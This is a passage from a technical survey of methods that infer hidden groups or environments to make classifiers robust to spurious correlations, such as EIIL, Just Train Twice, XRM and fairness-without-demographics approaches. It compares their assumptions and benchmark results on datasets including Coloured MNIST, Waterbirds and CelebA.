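- If the model predicts from $z$ alone, these two environments are a partition with the largest possible gap.

The proof is the Coloured MNIST calculation with $z$ in place of colour. Together, $z$ and the environment determine the label, and the same $z$ gives the opposite label in the other environment. The difference is therefore 1 at both values of $z$. The paper states the first half more broadly, for any environments that differ in how often $y$ and $z$ agree, but the proof covers only the complete split.

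The proof does not require $z$ to be spurious. If the reference model uses only shape, the partition with the largest gap splits the images by whether shape and label agree. Colour then has a constant relation to the label across the partition, and IRM would learn to ignore shape. EIIL finds a feature that the reference model relies on and trains the next model not to rely on it. Whether this helps depends on whether the feature is spurious. As Creager puts it, the method replaces the assumption that environment labels are available with the assumption that the reference model is not robust to the shifts of interest.

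### A shortcut through the scores

Creager and colleagues also give a faster method that needs no gradient ascent. They sort examples into bins by the reference model's score, then assign the examples with label 1 in each bin to one environment and those with label 0 to the other. Examples in the same bin have about the same score, but the label is always 1 in one environment and always 0 in the other, so the violation of invariance is as large as possible.

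Each bin allows two such assignments, because either label can go to environment 1. With ten bins there are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ combinations, or 512 different partitions if it does not matter which environment is called 1. All of them have the maximum sufficiency gap, but they are not equally useful.

Making the same choice in every bin splits the data by label, which is useless for invariance training. With only one label in each environment, the expected label is 1 in one and 0 in the other whatever the features are, so shape violates the constraint as badly as colour does. A model could satisfy the constraint only by predicting every label perfectly. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023), which proposes a successor to EIIL, adds a term to the training objective to rule out this split.

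The split by label can also have a sufficiency gap of 1 but a penalty of zero. Suppose the colour-only model gives a probability of 0.85 to the label that the colour suggests. Among images with label 1, 85% have the colour that suggests it, and each contributes $-0.15s$ to the derivative, where $s$ is the size of the output. The other 15% contribute $+0.85s$ each. These contributions cancel exactly, and the same happens for label 0, so the penalty is zero. Creager and colleagues argue that this split also maximises the penalty, but their proof measures the penalty in each bin separately and so does not account for the cancellation between bins.

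The useful choice is to switch at a score of 0.5, so that environment 1 receives the examples with label 1 above that score and those with label 0 below it. Environment 1 then contains the correct predictions and environment 2 the mistakes. A very confident model gives nearly all examples scores close to 0 or 1, so nearly all of them fall into two bins, and the minority label in each bin marks the errors. Creager and colleagues report that this happened on Coloured MNIST, where their shortcut amounted to splitting by errors. They also used the shortcut on a large collection of online comments, because the slower search brought no improvement there.

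### Results on digits and birds

Creager and colleagues published these Coloured MNIST results in 2021 (accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs):

| Method | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.3 | 13.8 |
| IRM with the supplied environments | 71.1 | 65.5 |
| EIIL, then IRM | 73.7 | 68.4 |
| EIIL with the binned shortcut, then IRM | 73.9 | 69.0 |
| EIIL with a colour-only reference model, then IRM | 75.9 | 68.0 |
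| ERM on greyscale images | 75.3 | 72.6 |

EIIL used no environment labels but did slightly better than IRM, which used the labels that came with the dataset. The three versions of EIIL have test scores within about a point of each other, as expected if they all produce roughly the same partition. The greyscale model gets no colour information, so its score shows how well this kind of network does when it has to use shape.

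The advantage of inferred environments over the supplied ones is small. The standard deviations for IRM and EIIL are 2.3 and 2.7 points, and a rerun in *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) gave 67.5% with the supplied environments and 68.0% with inferred ones. It is safer to conclude that inference made the environment labels unnecessary on this dataset.

*Repeated Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Mishra and Liu, 2022) gives better evidence that a sharper partition can beat the original one. Mishra and Liu placed handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds, with one usual background for each digit. In one environment 1% of the images had an unusual background, and in the other 2%. IRM did no better than ERM with these environments. When they regrouped the same images so that all those with unusual backgrounds were in one environment, IRM's test accuracy rose sharply.

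Some of the benefit comes from the grouping rather than the invariance penalty. IRM adds up the average losses of the environments, so in a perfect split of Coloured MNIST the 7,500 images where colour misleads carry as much weight as the 42,500 where it helps. Colour then agrees with the label in exactly half of the weighted data and is useless for prediction, so ordinary training with these weights would favour shape. Mishra and Liu found that weighting the inferred environments equally, without the penalty, matched IRM. The penalty can still matter when the split is imperfect. On a modified census dataset, Creager and colleagues found that it added about ten points.

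On Waterbirds, Group DRO trained on the environments EIIL inferred reached 78.7% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 60.3% for ERM and 84.6% for Group DRO with the true groups. Average accuracy stayed between 96.6% and 97.3%. EIIL closed about three-quarters of the gap in worst-group accuracy without group labels in the training data. It put most of the landbirds on water and waterbirds on land in the same environment, although it had no information about backgrounds.

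Even a perfect split by background would not reproduce the true groups. The smaller environment would contain 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. Group DRO uses the average loss of each environment, and waterbirds on land would make up less than a quarter of this one. In the true groups, they are a separate group. This may account for some of the remaining six points.

The partitions EIIL finds in practice are also far from perfect. In *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) used EIIL to split held-out data into two environments and measured how much the minority group's share of a class differed between them. The average difference was 28.7 percentage points, where perfect separation would give 100. They found this separation good enough for choosing a model's settings, which is less demanding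 than training on the environments.

### The reference model has to make the right mistakes

Creager and colleagues tested how much EIIL depends on its reference model by varying the share of flipped labels in Coloured MNIST. With the standard 25% flipped, ERM relies on colour, which agrees with the label 85% of the time on average. With fewer flipped labels, shape becomes the better predictor and ERM relies on it instead. They trained IRM on the supplied environments throughout.

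| Labels flipped | Test results |
|---|---|
| More than 20% | EIIL matches or exceeds IRM |
| 10% to 20% | EIIL does worse than IRM but better than ERM |
| Less than 10% | ERM does well and EIIL fails |

Colour and shape predict the label equally well when 15% of labels are flipped. Above that rate, an ideal classifier trained on the pooled data follows colour when the two disagree, so its mistakes are the images with a misleading colour. Below it, the classifier follows shape, and its mistakes are the images with a misleading shape. Splitting the data by errors then puts most of the images with flipped labels in their own environment, where shape predicts the wrong label. IRM then treats shape as unreliable and relies on colour, which is usually wrong at test.

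When Creager and colleagues replaced the trained reference model with one hand-coded to use only colour, EIIL did well at every level of noise. The failure therefore came from the trained reference model rather than the search or the final training step. But hand-coding a colour-only model requires already knowing that colour is the problem.

EIIL corrects a bad ERM model but spoils a good one, and someone who has only the pooled training data cannot tell which kind they have. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also notes that finding invariant structure in pooled data requires some additional assumption, which other researchers have proved in general.

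A regression experiment shows the same dependence on a continuous scale. The set-up resembles the IRM paper's small example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, but has several causal features in place of $X_1$ and noisy copies of the target's components in place of $X_2$. The ideal model gives each causal feature a weight of 1 and each copy a weight of 0. The mean squared error of the causal weights was 0.83 for ERM, 0.67 for IRM with the supplied environments, and 0.15 for EIIL. Each method's error on the copies' weights was nearly the same as on the causal weights. EIIL's error varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of 0.19 over five runs.

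Creager and colleagues then built reference models that mixed the two sets of features in different proportions, from purely causal to purely spurious. EIIL recovered good weights only when the reference model relied mostly on the spurious features.

### When to stop training it

On Waterbirds, the reference model was an ERM network trained for one epoch. Training it for longer gave worse results. Creager and colleagues suggest that a network learns easy features such as the background first, so its performance differs most between the groups early in training.

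Another, simpler reason follows from the formula for the penalty. A fully trained network makes no mistakes on the Waterbirds training images, so every $g_i$ is negative and the terms don't cancel in either environment. Every partition then has the same penalty, and the search has no basis for choosing one. Some versions of the method square the two gradient terms, as Creager and colleagues do in their proof and Mishra and Liu do throughout. The best partition of a perfectly fitted dataset then puts all the examples in one environment.

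The number of epochs is therefore a critical setting. Creager and colleagues suggest choosing it by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, if that can be measured, or choosing a reference model whose accuracy drops sharply on validation data with the kind of shift expected later. Both options need information about groups or shifts. Pezeshki and colleagues' main objection to methods that split by training error is that researchers use validation data with human-annotated environments to decide when to stop, although the method was supposed to discover those environments itself. The settings for the final Group DRO model on Waterbirds also came from earlier work that had used group-labelled validation data. Group labels therefore contributed to EIIL's Waterbirds result, even though training did not use them.

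### Looking for a more biased model

Mishra and Liu try to make the reference model rely more heavily on the spurious pattern. After one round of EIIL, they train a new ERM model on only the larger inferred environment, where most examples follow that pattern. They then use the new model to divide the full data again, and repeat the process up to nine times.

This helped when the first reference model was only partly biased. On the digits with 1% and 2% unusual backgrounds, each round moved more of the unusual images into the smaller environment, and the final model clearly beat ordinary EIIL. On Coloured MNIST, it had little room to improve results because ERM relies almost entirely on colour from the start, though the results varied less between runs. Creager recalls trying a rudimentary version of the idea early on and finding it unstable.

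Repeating the inference was not enough when the first model was good. In another version of the dataset, 10% and 20% of the images had unusual backgrounds, which was enough for ERM to learn the digits themselves, and ERM was the best method. EIIL did worse than IRM, and repeating the inference recovered only part of the difference. Mishra and Liu add that in practice it may be hard to check whether a dataset meets their assumption that the spurious features are more informative than the causal ones.

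A more recent approach by Wang and colleagues needs no separate reference model. They train a network briefly, measure how strongly it favours each example's true label over the other, and split the data at the median. They then continue training the same network with invariance penalties across the two halves. On Waterbirds, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 78.9%, compared with 69.0% when the same kind of split came from a separate, frozen network.

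That ten-point difference almost disappeared after the next step of their method, which refits the network's last layer on validation data with known groups. Worst-group accuracy was then 90.3% with the network's own split and 90.6% with the frozen one.

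## Inferring groups from mistakes, clusters and fragile predictions

EIIL in effect divides the training data by the reference model's mistakes, so that model's training must stop before the mistakes disappear. Other methods use different signals to infer neglected groups, and each choice of signal involves an assumption about what a group is. Many of these methods also need a validation set with group labels, which provides some of the information they are meant to infer.

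### Mistakes made early in training

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, first tested when a spurious feature does harm. They coloured handwritten digits so that 99% of the training images of each digit had that digit's usual colour, then tested on images where digit and colour were unrelated. A network trained to name the colour scored 99.97%, but one trained to name the digit scored 50.3%, compared with 96.4% when digit and colour were also unrelated in training. The link was equally strong in both tasks, so they concluded that a spurious feature is harmful only if it is easier to learn than the intended one. They also found that a network first fits the examples that follow the easy feature, while its loss on the others initially rises.

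Their method trains two networks side by side. The first is deliberately biased by the loss $(1-p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the probability it gives to the correct label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the usual cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^q$, so the examples that the network already finds easy dominate its training. The second network uses ordinary cross-entropy but weights each example by

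$$W=\frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B+\ell_D}$$

where $\ell_B$ and $\ell_D$ are the losses of the biased and the second network. If these are 2 and 0.5, the example gets a weight of 0.8. If the biased network's loss is only 0.05, the weight drops to 0.09. A group here is whatever the easy rule gets wrong, and an example can belong to it to a greater or lesser degree.

When 99.5% of the training images had their usual colour, this raised accuracy from 35.3% to 63.4% on a test set with equal numbers of every digit and colour combination. Group DRO, which was given the colour labels, reached 59.7%. These figures are averages over all combinations, so they do not measure accuracy on the worst one.

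*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler procedure. It trains an ERM model for a limited time, lists the training examples that model gets wrong, and trains a second model on a dataset that contains each listed example $\lambda$ times. Setting $\lambda=1$ gives ordinary training. The list is the same partition that EIIL's search favours, and the two methods differ only in how they use it. If the list for Waterbirds contained exactly the 240 birds on unusual backgrounds, $\lambda=19$ would give them about the same total weight as the other 4,555 images.

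The researchers tested it on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words are a spurious sign of contradiction. Across the four datasets, worst-group accuracy rose by an average of 16.2 points over ERM, closing 75% of the gap to Group DRO, while average accuracy fell by 4.2 points. They chose the settings, including $\lambda$ and the length of the first training run, by worst-group error on a group-labelled validation set. They consider such labels essential for tuning this kind of method.

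A list of mistakes can also contain many examples from the majority. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, worked out how many to expect. Suppose a share $\rho$ of the examples follow the spurious pattern, and the early model's predictions follow it except in a share $\varepsilon$ of cases. The proportion of minority examples among the mistakes is then

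$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho+(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With $\rho=0.95$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, this is 72%. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, it is only 32%, because the majority is so large that even a low error rate adds many of its members to the list. The list also includes examples with wrong labels, and retraining gives them extra weight.

Garg and colleagues' own method builds the division into the classifier. The network starts with one output per class, then splits each class into an easy part, which it classified correctly, and a hard part, which it misclassified. Each part gets its own output, and the process can repeat. On Waterbirds, the hard landbird part received 82.2% of the landbirds on water, and the hard waterbird part received 74.4% of the waterbirds on land. The easy parts kept about nine-tenths of the birds on their usual backgrounds. At those rates, the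 hard parts could still hold about 380 training images of birds on their usual backgrounds, alongside about 190 of birds on unusual ones.

Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA. To choose the settings without group labels, the researchers used the lowest accuracy among the groups that the network had inferred in the validation data.

### Clusters of similar examples

GEORGE, which Sohoni and colleagues proposed in 2020, assumes that examples of one class belong to the same group if an ERM network represents them similarly. It clusters the network's representations and uses the clusters as hidden subclasses to train a robust model. In the comparison by Garg and colleagues, its worst-group accuracy was 76.2% on Waterbirds and 53.7% on CelebA, well below the 90.7% and 89.3% that Group DRO reached with true groups. It came much closer to Group DRO on a five-class version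 of Coloured MNIST, scoring 76.4% against 78.5%, while ERM scored zero.

Clustering is riskier on the usual two-class Coloured MNIST. If the clusters within each class follow shape, some groups consist entirely of images with flipped labels. A model trained to do well in every group would then rely on colour, as happens when EIIL starts from a reference model that uses shape.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, compute the average representation of each class and treat an example as part of a minority if it lies closer to another class's average than to its own class's. This amounts to listing the mistakes of a classifier that assigns every example to the class with the nearest average, although the paper describes it as using the way examples cluster.

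Their theory shows when those mistakes are the right ones. Let the label $y$ and a spurious feature $a$ each be $+1$ or $-1$, with $a=y$ in a share $\rho$ of cases, and let the representation contain $y$ and $Ba$, where $B$ is the strength of the spurious feature. The average for class $y$ is then $y$ in the first coordinate and $(2\rho-1)By$ in the second. The nearest average depends on the sign of

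$$(2\rho-1)B^2a+y$$

If $(2\rho-1)B^2>1$, the spurious feature determines the sign and the minority consists of exactly the examples with $a\neq y$. At $\rho=0.95$, this requires $B$ greater than about 1.05. If the feature is weaker, the method finds no minority.

Li and colleagues estimate where a class would lie if the data were balanced by taking the midpoint between the averages of its majority and minority groups. They rescale the features to bring examples closer to that point, then refit the classifier. The method's worst-group accuracy was 91.1% on Waterbirds, 84.3% on CelebA and 79.5% on CivilComments. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 31.2% to 70.2%, compared with 74.5% for Group DRO.

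The method uses no group labels, but it learns the rescaling from the validation images. On Waterbirds, these images are balanced by background, so the score benefits from the group information used to build the split. CelebA's validation set is about as unbalanced as its training set, so the result there is better evidence for the method.

*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) clusters images with CLIP, a general-purpose vision model trained on images and captions. The clusters do not depend on a reference model's mistakes, but the method assumes that CLIP represents members of a group similarly. It then trains an image generator to produce pictures resembling each cluster, adds generated images of the rare clusters to the training data, and refits the classifier's last layer on a synthetic validation set that balances the clusters. Worst-group accuracy was 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA.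 The refitting appears to contribute most. On Waterbirds, the extra training images alone raised worst-group accuracy from 73.2% to 77.5%, while refitting alone raised it to as much as 88.6%.

Luo and colleagues measured how well the clusters match the spurious feature by calculating the share of images that have their cluster's most common background (Waterbirds) or gender (CelebA). This share was 93.7% on Waterbirds and 98.2% on CelebA. With one cluster per class, it would already be 86% on Waterbirds, because most birds are on their usual background, but only 58% on CelebA. The CelebA clusters are therefore more informative, although having over a thousand of them also makes a high score easier to reach.

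The size of the synthetic validation set matters too. Refitting with 8, 12 and 16 images per cluster token gave 84.1%, 88.6% and 85.9% on Waterbirds. Luo and colleagues provide no rule for choosing among these sizes without group labels.

### Mistakes on held-out examples

Pezeshki and colleagues designed Cross-Risk Minimisation (XRM) to work without group labels at any stage. It evaluates each training example using the predictions of a network that has not trained on it, because a network can memorise a rare training example and so classify it correctly.

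The procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the training data at random into two halves and train one of two "twin" networks on each half.
2. At each training step, find the class that the twin which did not train on an example considers most likely, and its probability $p$. Replace the example's current label with that class with probability $\big(p-\tfrac1C\big)\tfrac{C}{C-1}$, where $C$ is the number of classes.
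3. Continue until training converges, with each twin learning the current labels of its own half.
4. Return to the original labels. Put an example in one environment if either twin misclassifies it, and in the other if both are right.

With two classes, the probability of changing the label is $2p-1$. A twin that assigns 90% probability to the wrong class changes the label 80% of the time, and one that assigns 50% never changes it. Changes are therefore rare at the start of training, when the predictions are close to chance.

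Without relabelling, the twins would be too accurate to separate the groups. An ordinary network correctly classifies around 60% of unseen waterbirds on land, so its mistakes would identify fewer than half of them. Relabelling some of these birds as landbirds makes the twin that trains on them associate land more strongly with landbirds, so it misclassifies more waterbirds on land in the other half of the data. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an echo chamber. On Waterbirds, nearly all the relabelling occurred in the two small groups and levelled off as training went on, so the stopping time did not need to be precise.

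XRM also needs settings for its twins, and Pezeshki and colleagues pick those that leave the most labels changed at the end of training. On Waterbirds, the number of changed labels closely tracked the final model's worst-group accuracy. The rule treats every confident mistake on a held-out example as a sign of a spurious feature, although a wrong label can also cause such a mistake.

The final groups are the combinations of original label and inferred environment. The fourth step also assigns validation examples to environments, although neither twin has trained on them, so the inferred groups can be used to choose settings for Group DRO. Finding the environments takes about as long as one ordinary training run.

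Like the methods based on early mistakes, XRM assumes that the spurious feature is the one networks learn fastest, and it fails on versions of Coloured MNIST where colour is the invariant feature. The following table gives the worst-group accuracy (%) of Group DRO with different sources of groups. Without group information, Group DRO treats the classes as groups.

| Dataset | Classes only | Human groups | XRM groups |
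|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3 | 86.5 | 88.1 |
| CelebA | 68.4 | 88.3 | 89.1 |
| MultiNLI | 68.6 | 73.4 | 72.1 |
| CivilComments | 66.6 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 72.5 | 80.3 | 77.5 |
| ImagenetBG (objects on varied backgrounds) | 78.3 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| Coloured MNIST | 9.9 | 10.1 | 69.7 |
| Average of all seven | 61.6 | 70.1 | 78.1 |
| Average without Coloured MNIST | 70.3 | 80.1 | 79.5 |

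XRM's eight-point advantage over human groups comes entirely from Coloured MNIST. The "human" groups there are based on the two environments supplied with the dataset. Colour predicts the label well in both, so Group DRO does not discourage a model from using it. When Nam and colleagues gave Group DRO each image's colour, it did much better than ordinary training. The Coloured MNIST result therefore reflects a poor choice of environments more than a limit on what people can label. On the other six datasets, XRM did about as well as human group labels without using any.

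XRM's groups were less reliable with other training methods. When Pezeshki and colleagues replaced Group DRO with subsampling, which discards examples until the groups are equal in size, the average over those six datasets was 71.7% with XRM's groups and 75.1% with human ones. On CivilComments, XRM's groups gave 44.6% and human ones 71.1%, while balancing the classes alone gave 65.4%.

They also tested XRM on five domain-generalisation datasets by giving its environments to a method that matches feature statistics across environments. The method's accuracy in the worst test environment averaged 49.4% with XRM's environments and 49.3% with the supplied ones, compared with 46.7% for ERM.

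### Fragile predictions after training

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, looks for groups in a fully trained network, which makes almost no training mistakes. He hypothesises that the network classifies most examples by a shared rule and memorises the exceptions one by one, and that small changes to the input therefore change its predictions on the exceptions more often. He blurs every training image and records whether the predicted class changes. This requires two predictions per image, and he doesn't have to decide when to stop training.

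On Waterbirds, the blur changed the prediction for 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. In total, the prediction changed for 462 images, 169 of them in the minority groups. Kumar then divided each class by whether the prediction had changed and retrained with equal weight on the four parts. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when he balanced the true groups.

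The many false alarms make this balancing only partial. The reported rates imply that, in the reweighted training data, about 26% of waterbirds are on land and 18% of landbirds are on water, whereas balancing the true groups would make both figures 50%. Accuracy on landbirds on water rose by only 3 points, compared with 12 when the true groups were used. False alarms may have limited the gain for this group, although Kumar considers them fairly harmless.

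Choosing a blur also involves guessing what the spurious feature looks like. Kumar chose a blur that was strong enough to remove fine detail but preserved coarse structure and colour. It leaves a lake recognisable but can hide a bird's details, so the predictions that change may be the ones that depended on the bird. If the spurious feature were a small mark on an X-ray, the same blur might remove it and flag the majority instead. Kumar tested one dataset with one random seed, did not vary the strength of the blur, and did not compare his method with other ways of inferring groups.

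Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, build more prior knowledge into their method. They create environments by transforming the data and learn how often to apply each transformation while the model trains. On Coloured MNIST, the transformations vary how strongly colour agrees with the label, and the adaptive version of IRM scored 72.3%, compared with 66.8% for standard IRM. Choosing those transformations requires knowing that colour is the problem, and they acknowledge that someone still has to specify the family. On Waterbirds, their adaptive Group DRO scored 87.8%, compared with a published 86.0% for the standard version, but both versions scored 78.0% with a smaller network.

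### What the labelled validation set contributes

Pezeshki and colleagues collected the scores of earlier methods with and without a group-labelled validation set. None of them used group labels in training (worst-group accuracy in per cent):

| Method | Waterbirds, labelled validation | Waterbirds, no group labels | CelebA, labelled validation | CelebA, no group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 75.0 | 77.2 | 53.0 |
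| EIIL | 78.7 | 64.5 | 77.8 | 41.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 71.2 | 81.1 | 48.3 |
| XRM with Group DRO | – | 88.1 | – | 89.1 |

In Pezeshki and colleagues' runs, ERM without group labels scored 66.4% on Waterbirds and 54.3% on CelebA. Without a group-labelled validation set, EIIL scored lower than ERM on both datasets, and Just Train Twice scored lower on CelebA. Much of these methods' performance therefore depends on people having identified the groups in the validation data.

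Average accuracy helps explain the losses. On CelebA, the average accuracy of Just Train Twice was 88.0% with group-labelled validation data and 95.9% without, and EIIL's rose from 89.5% to 95.7%. Ordinary training (ERM) averages about 95%, so selection without group labels seems to have favoured settings close to it. Selection by average accuracy would be expected to do this, because blond men make up only 182 of CelebA's 19,867 validation photographs. The Waterbirds validation set contains many birds on unusual backgrounds, so failures on them noticeably lower the average. This may be why the methods generally lost less on Waterbirds.

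A validation set with group labels can help even if training doesn't change. On CivilComments, the benchmark closest to fairness, using human group labels to choose ERM's settings raised its worst-group accuracy from 67.2% to 74.0%. This was as good as training a robust model with Group DRO, which reached 73.8% with human groups and 72.2% with XRM's.

Deep feature reweighting uses such labels directly, by refitting the last layer of an ERM model on group-balanced validation data. In the comparison by Luo and colleagues, it scored 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, well above Just Train Twice with the same kind of labels. If a labelled validation set is available, inferring groups in the training data has to beat this much simpler alternative.

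Published comparisons do not always separate methods that use no group labels from those that use them only for validation. Li and colleagues list Just Train Twice among the methods that use no group labels, but it obtained the scores they give, 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, with a labelled validation set. Scores can also differ between papers. EIIL scores 78.7% on Waterbirds in Pezeshki and colleagues' table but 87.3% in Garg and colleagues' table, so small differences between quoted results mean little. Pezeshki and colleagues describe Just Train Twice, which averages 58.9% on four datasets, as the second-best method without any group labels, but their own table lists bias amplification at 79.8%, just behind XRM at 80.4%. XRM's results are strong evidence that inference can work without labelled validation data, and the bias amplification result also supports this.

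Even true group labels may not be enough when the minority is very small. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five ways of correcting biased image classifiers, including Group DRO and deep feature reweighting. They used small datasets with very strong spurious correlations, which, unlike in Waterbirds, were also present in the validation data. They tested each method that needs group labels with both the true labels and labels inferred by clustering heatmaps of the image regions behind each prediction.

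The heatmap clustering worked poorly when features were complex or groups were very unequal. The most consistently effective correction needed no group labels. It adds images to the training data, each altered just enough to reverse the model's decision. Delzer and Bender did not test EIIL, Just Train Twice or XRM, so their study does not show how well those methods would work on such data.

They also found that validation sets contained too few minority examples to choose methods and settings reliably. If a model's true accuracy on a group is 80%, an estimate from 182 examples has a standard error of 3 percentage points. With 20 examples, the standard error is 9 points, which is too large to distinguish most of the methods compared here.

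## Protecting groups without identifying them

Dividing the data into inferred groups and training on them works only if the division captures the groups that need help. Some fairness methods skip this step and try to protect every group of a certain kind at once, without needing to identify which ones the model was failing. Creager and colleagues say that two of these methods, adversarial reweighting and multiaccuracy, inspired EIIL.

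### A ceiling for every large group

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, consider services that keep retraining on their own users' data. If a speech recogniser works badly for people with a minority accent, some of them stop using it. The next version then has fewer recordings of that accent to learn from and may work even worse for those who stay. In their model, the expected number of users from group $k$ changes from one round to the next as

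$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(R_k(\theta^{(t)})\big)+b_k$$

where $R_k$ is the group's average loss, $\nu$ is the share of users who stay at that loss, and $b_k$ is the number of new users.

This can go wrong even if the service starts out fair. Suppose the right answer is always −1 for one group and 1 for the other, the model has to give everyone the same answer, and the loss is the squared error. With equal groups, ordinary training produces the answer 0, and both groups have a loss of 1. If a share $e^{-\text{loss}}$ of each group's users stays each round, any small difference in size between the groups grows by a factor of $3/e\approx1.10$ per round, because the model's answer moves towards the larger group's right answer. In the end the model serves one group almost perfectly, while the other has a loss close to 4.

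Group DRO could prevent this, but it needs group labels. Hashimoto and colleagues assume only a minimum group size. Suppose a model's losses on ten people are 0.1 for eight of them, 1.0 for the ninth and 2.0 for the tenth. The mean loss is 0.38. The two largest losses average 1.5, so no group of two or more people can have a higher average. Training that reduces this figure lowers the upper bound on the average loss of every group that makes up at least a fifth of the population, including groups that nobody has thought of.

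Their method uses a smoother ceiling. If a group makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the population, then for any threshold $\eta$

$$R_k\ \le\ \eta+\sqrt{\tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big]}$$

where $(\ell-\eta)_+$ is the amount by which a loss exceeds $\eta$, or zero if it doesn't. The group's average excess is at most the square root of its average squared excess, and that average is at most $1/\alpha$ times the one for the whole population. Training on the right-hand side ignores losses below $\eta$ and concentrates on the largest ones. For the ten losses and $\alpha=0.2$, the best threshold gives a ceiling of 1.59.

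The published bound has a larger constant in place of $\sqrt{1/\alpha}$. In the same example it gives an upper limit of 2.0, which is just the largest single loss. The larger constant matters less in training, where the researchers treat $\eta$ as a hyperparameter and the constant drops out.

In a simulation with two groups that started at equal size, one group's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds of ordinary training in most runs, but stayed at about 80% with the robust method. The researchers also trained text-completion systems on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, mixed in five proportions, and asked 1,000 crowdworkers to type tweets with them. In simulations based on the workers' answers, the minority's median satisfaction was 4.0 out of 5 with the robust method and 3.7 with ordinary training, and retention was 85% and 70% respectively. The workers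 copied assigned tweets, and nobody ran the retraining loop on a live service, so this is only indirect evidence about real users.

A drawback of the method is that the examples with the largest losses may be mislabelled. If the ten losses are cross-entropies, a loss of 2.0 means the model gave the recorded label a probability of 13.5%. The person may belong to a neglected group, or the model may be right and the label wrong. The ceiling is the same in both cases, but lowering the loss on a wrong label makes predictions worse for similar people. Hashimoto and colleagues leave this problem open. They also consider the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions, where the people with the largest losses may not be the groups known to suffer discrimination.

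### Groups that a second model can recognise

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, try to avoid chasing scattered errors. They assume that a disadvantaged group is at least partly recognisable from the inputs and labels, as when race correlates with postcode. Two models train in turn. The learner makes the predictions, and the adversary $f_\phi(x,y)$ gives each example a number between 0 and 1, which becomes a weight:

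$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\ \sum_{i=1}^n\lambda_i\,\ell_i(\theta),\qquad \lambda_i=1+n\,\frac{f_\phi(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_j f_\phi(x_j,y_j)}$$

Dividing the sum by $n$ shows what the learner minimises:

$$\frac1n\sum_i\lambda_i\ell_i=\frac1n\sum_i\ell_i+\frac{\sum_i f_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

The first term is the ordinary average loss, and the second is the average loss in the region the adversary selects. If the adversary could select any set of examples, it would choose only the example with the largest loss. Keeping the adversary simple is therefore the only protection against outliers. Lahoti and colleagues found that a linear adversary worked best on their datasets.

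Even a linear adversary can pick out wrong labels to some extent, because it has access to the label as well as the inputs. It can select people with a positive label whose features look negative, a group that includes many of the wrong labels. When the researchers flipped labels at random in the Adult census data, their method got worse. It performed about as well as the method of Hashimoto and colleagues until the share of wrong labels passed 20%, the minimum group size the researchers had set for the Hashimoto method. Above 20%, the Hashimoto method deteriorated much further.

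The main experiment used three datasets, Adult, LSAC and COMPAS. LSAC covers law school applicants, and COMPAS contains the reoffending scores from the ProPublica dispute. The researchers removed sex and race from the data and chose all settings by overall performance, so they used group labels only in the final evaluation. They measured AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. "DRO" is the method of Hashimoto and colleagues, also tuned for overall AUC.

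| Dataset | Ordinary, overall | Ordinary, worst group | DRO, overall | DRO, worst group | Adversarial, overall | Adversarial, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.898 | 0.867 | 0.899 | 0.869 | 0.907 | 0.881 |
| LSAC | 0.813 | 0.790 | 0.709 | 0.683 | 0.823 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS | 0.748 | 0.674 | 0.699 | 0.616 | 0.743 | 0.658 |

Adversarial reweighting improved performance for the worst group by about a point on two datasets but reduced it by 1.6 points on COMPAS. Lahoti and colleagues attribute the drop to noisy labels and groups that are harder to recognise. A linear model could infer race with 61% accuracy on COMPAS, compared with 90% on Adult and 94% on LSAC. These accuracies are hard to interpret without the group sizes, because always guessing the same race would be right 90% of the time in a dataset where 90% of people are of that race.

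The largest gain was for the smallest protected group in Adult, whose AUC rose from 0.875 to 0.942. But only 23% of the people in Adult have a positive label, and the adversary gave high weights to all of them, even those the learner classified correctly. The researchers also weighted examples by the inverse size of their true group, which gave 0.883, and by the inverse size of each combination of group and label, which gave 0.932. Much of the gain may therefore come from balancing the labels rather than from finding a neglected group.

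### Auditing every computable group

The third approach starts with a long list of possible groups. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, take a class $\mathcal C$ of groups whose membership one can compute from a person's data by a simple rule, such as any combination of four attributes. The groups may overlap, but each must make up at least a share $\gamma$ of the population. A predictor $f$ is multiaccurate if its average error is small in all of them:

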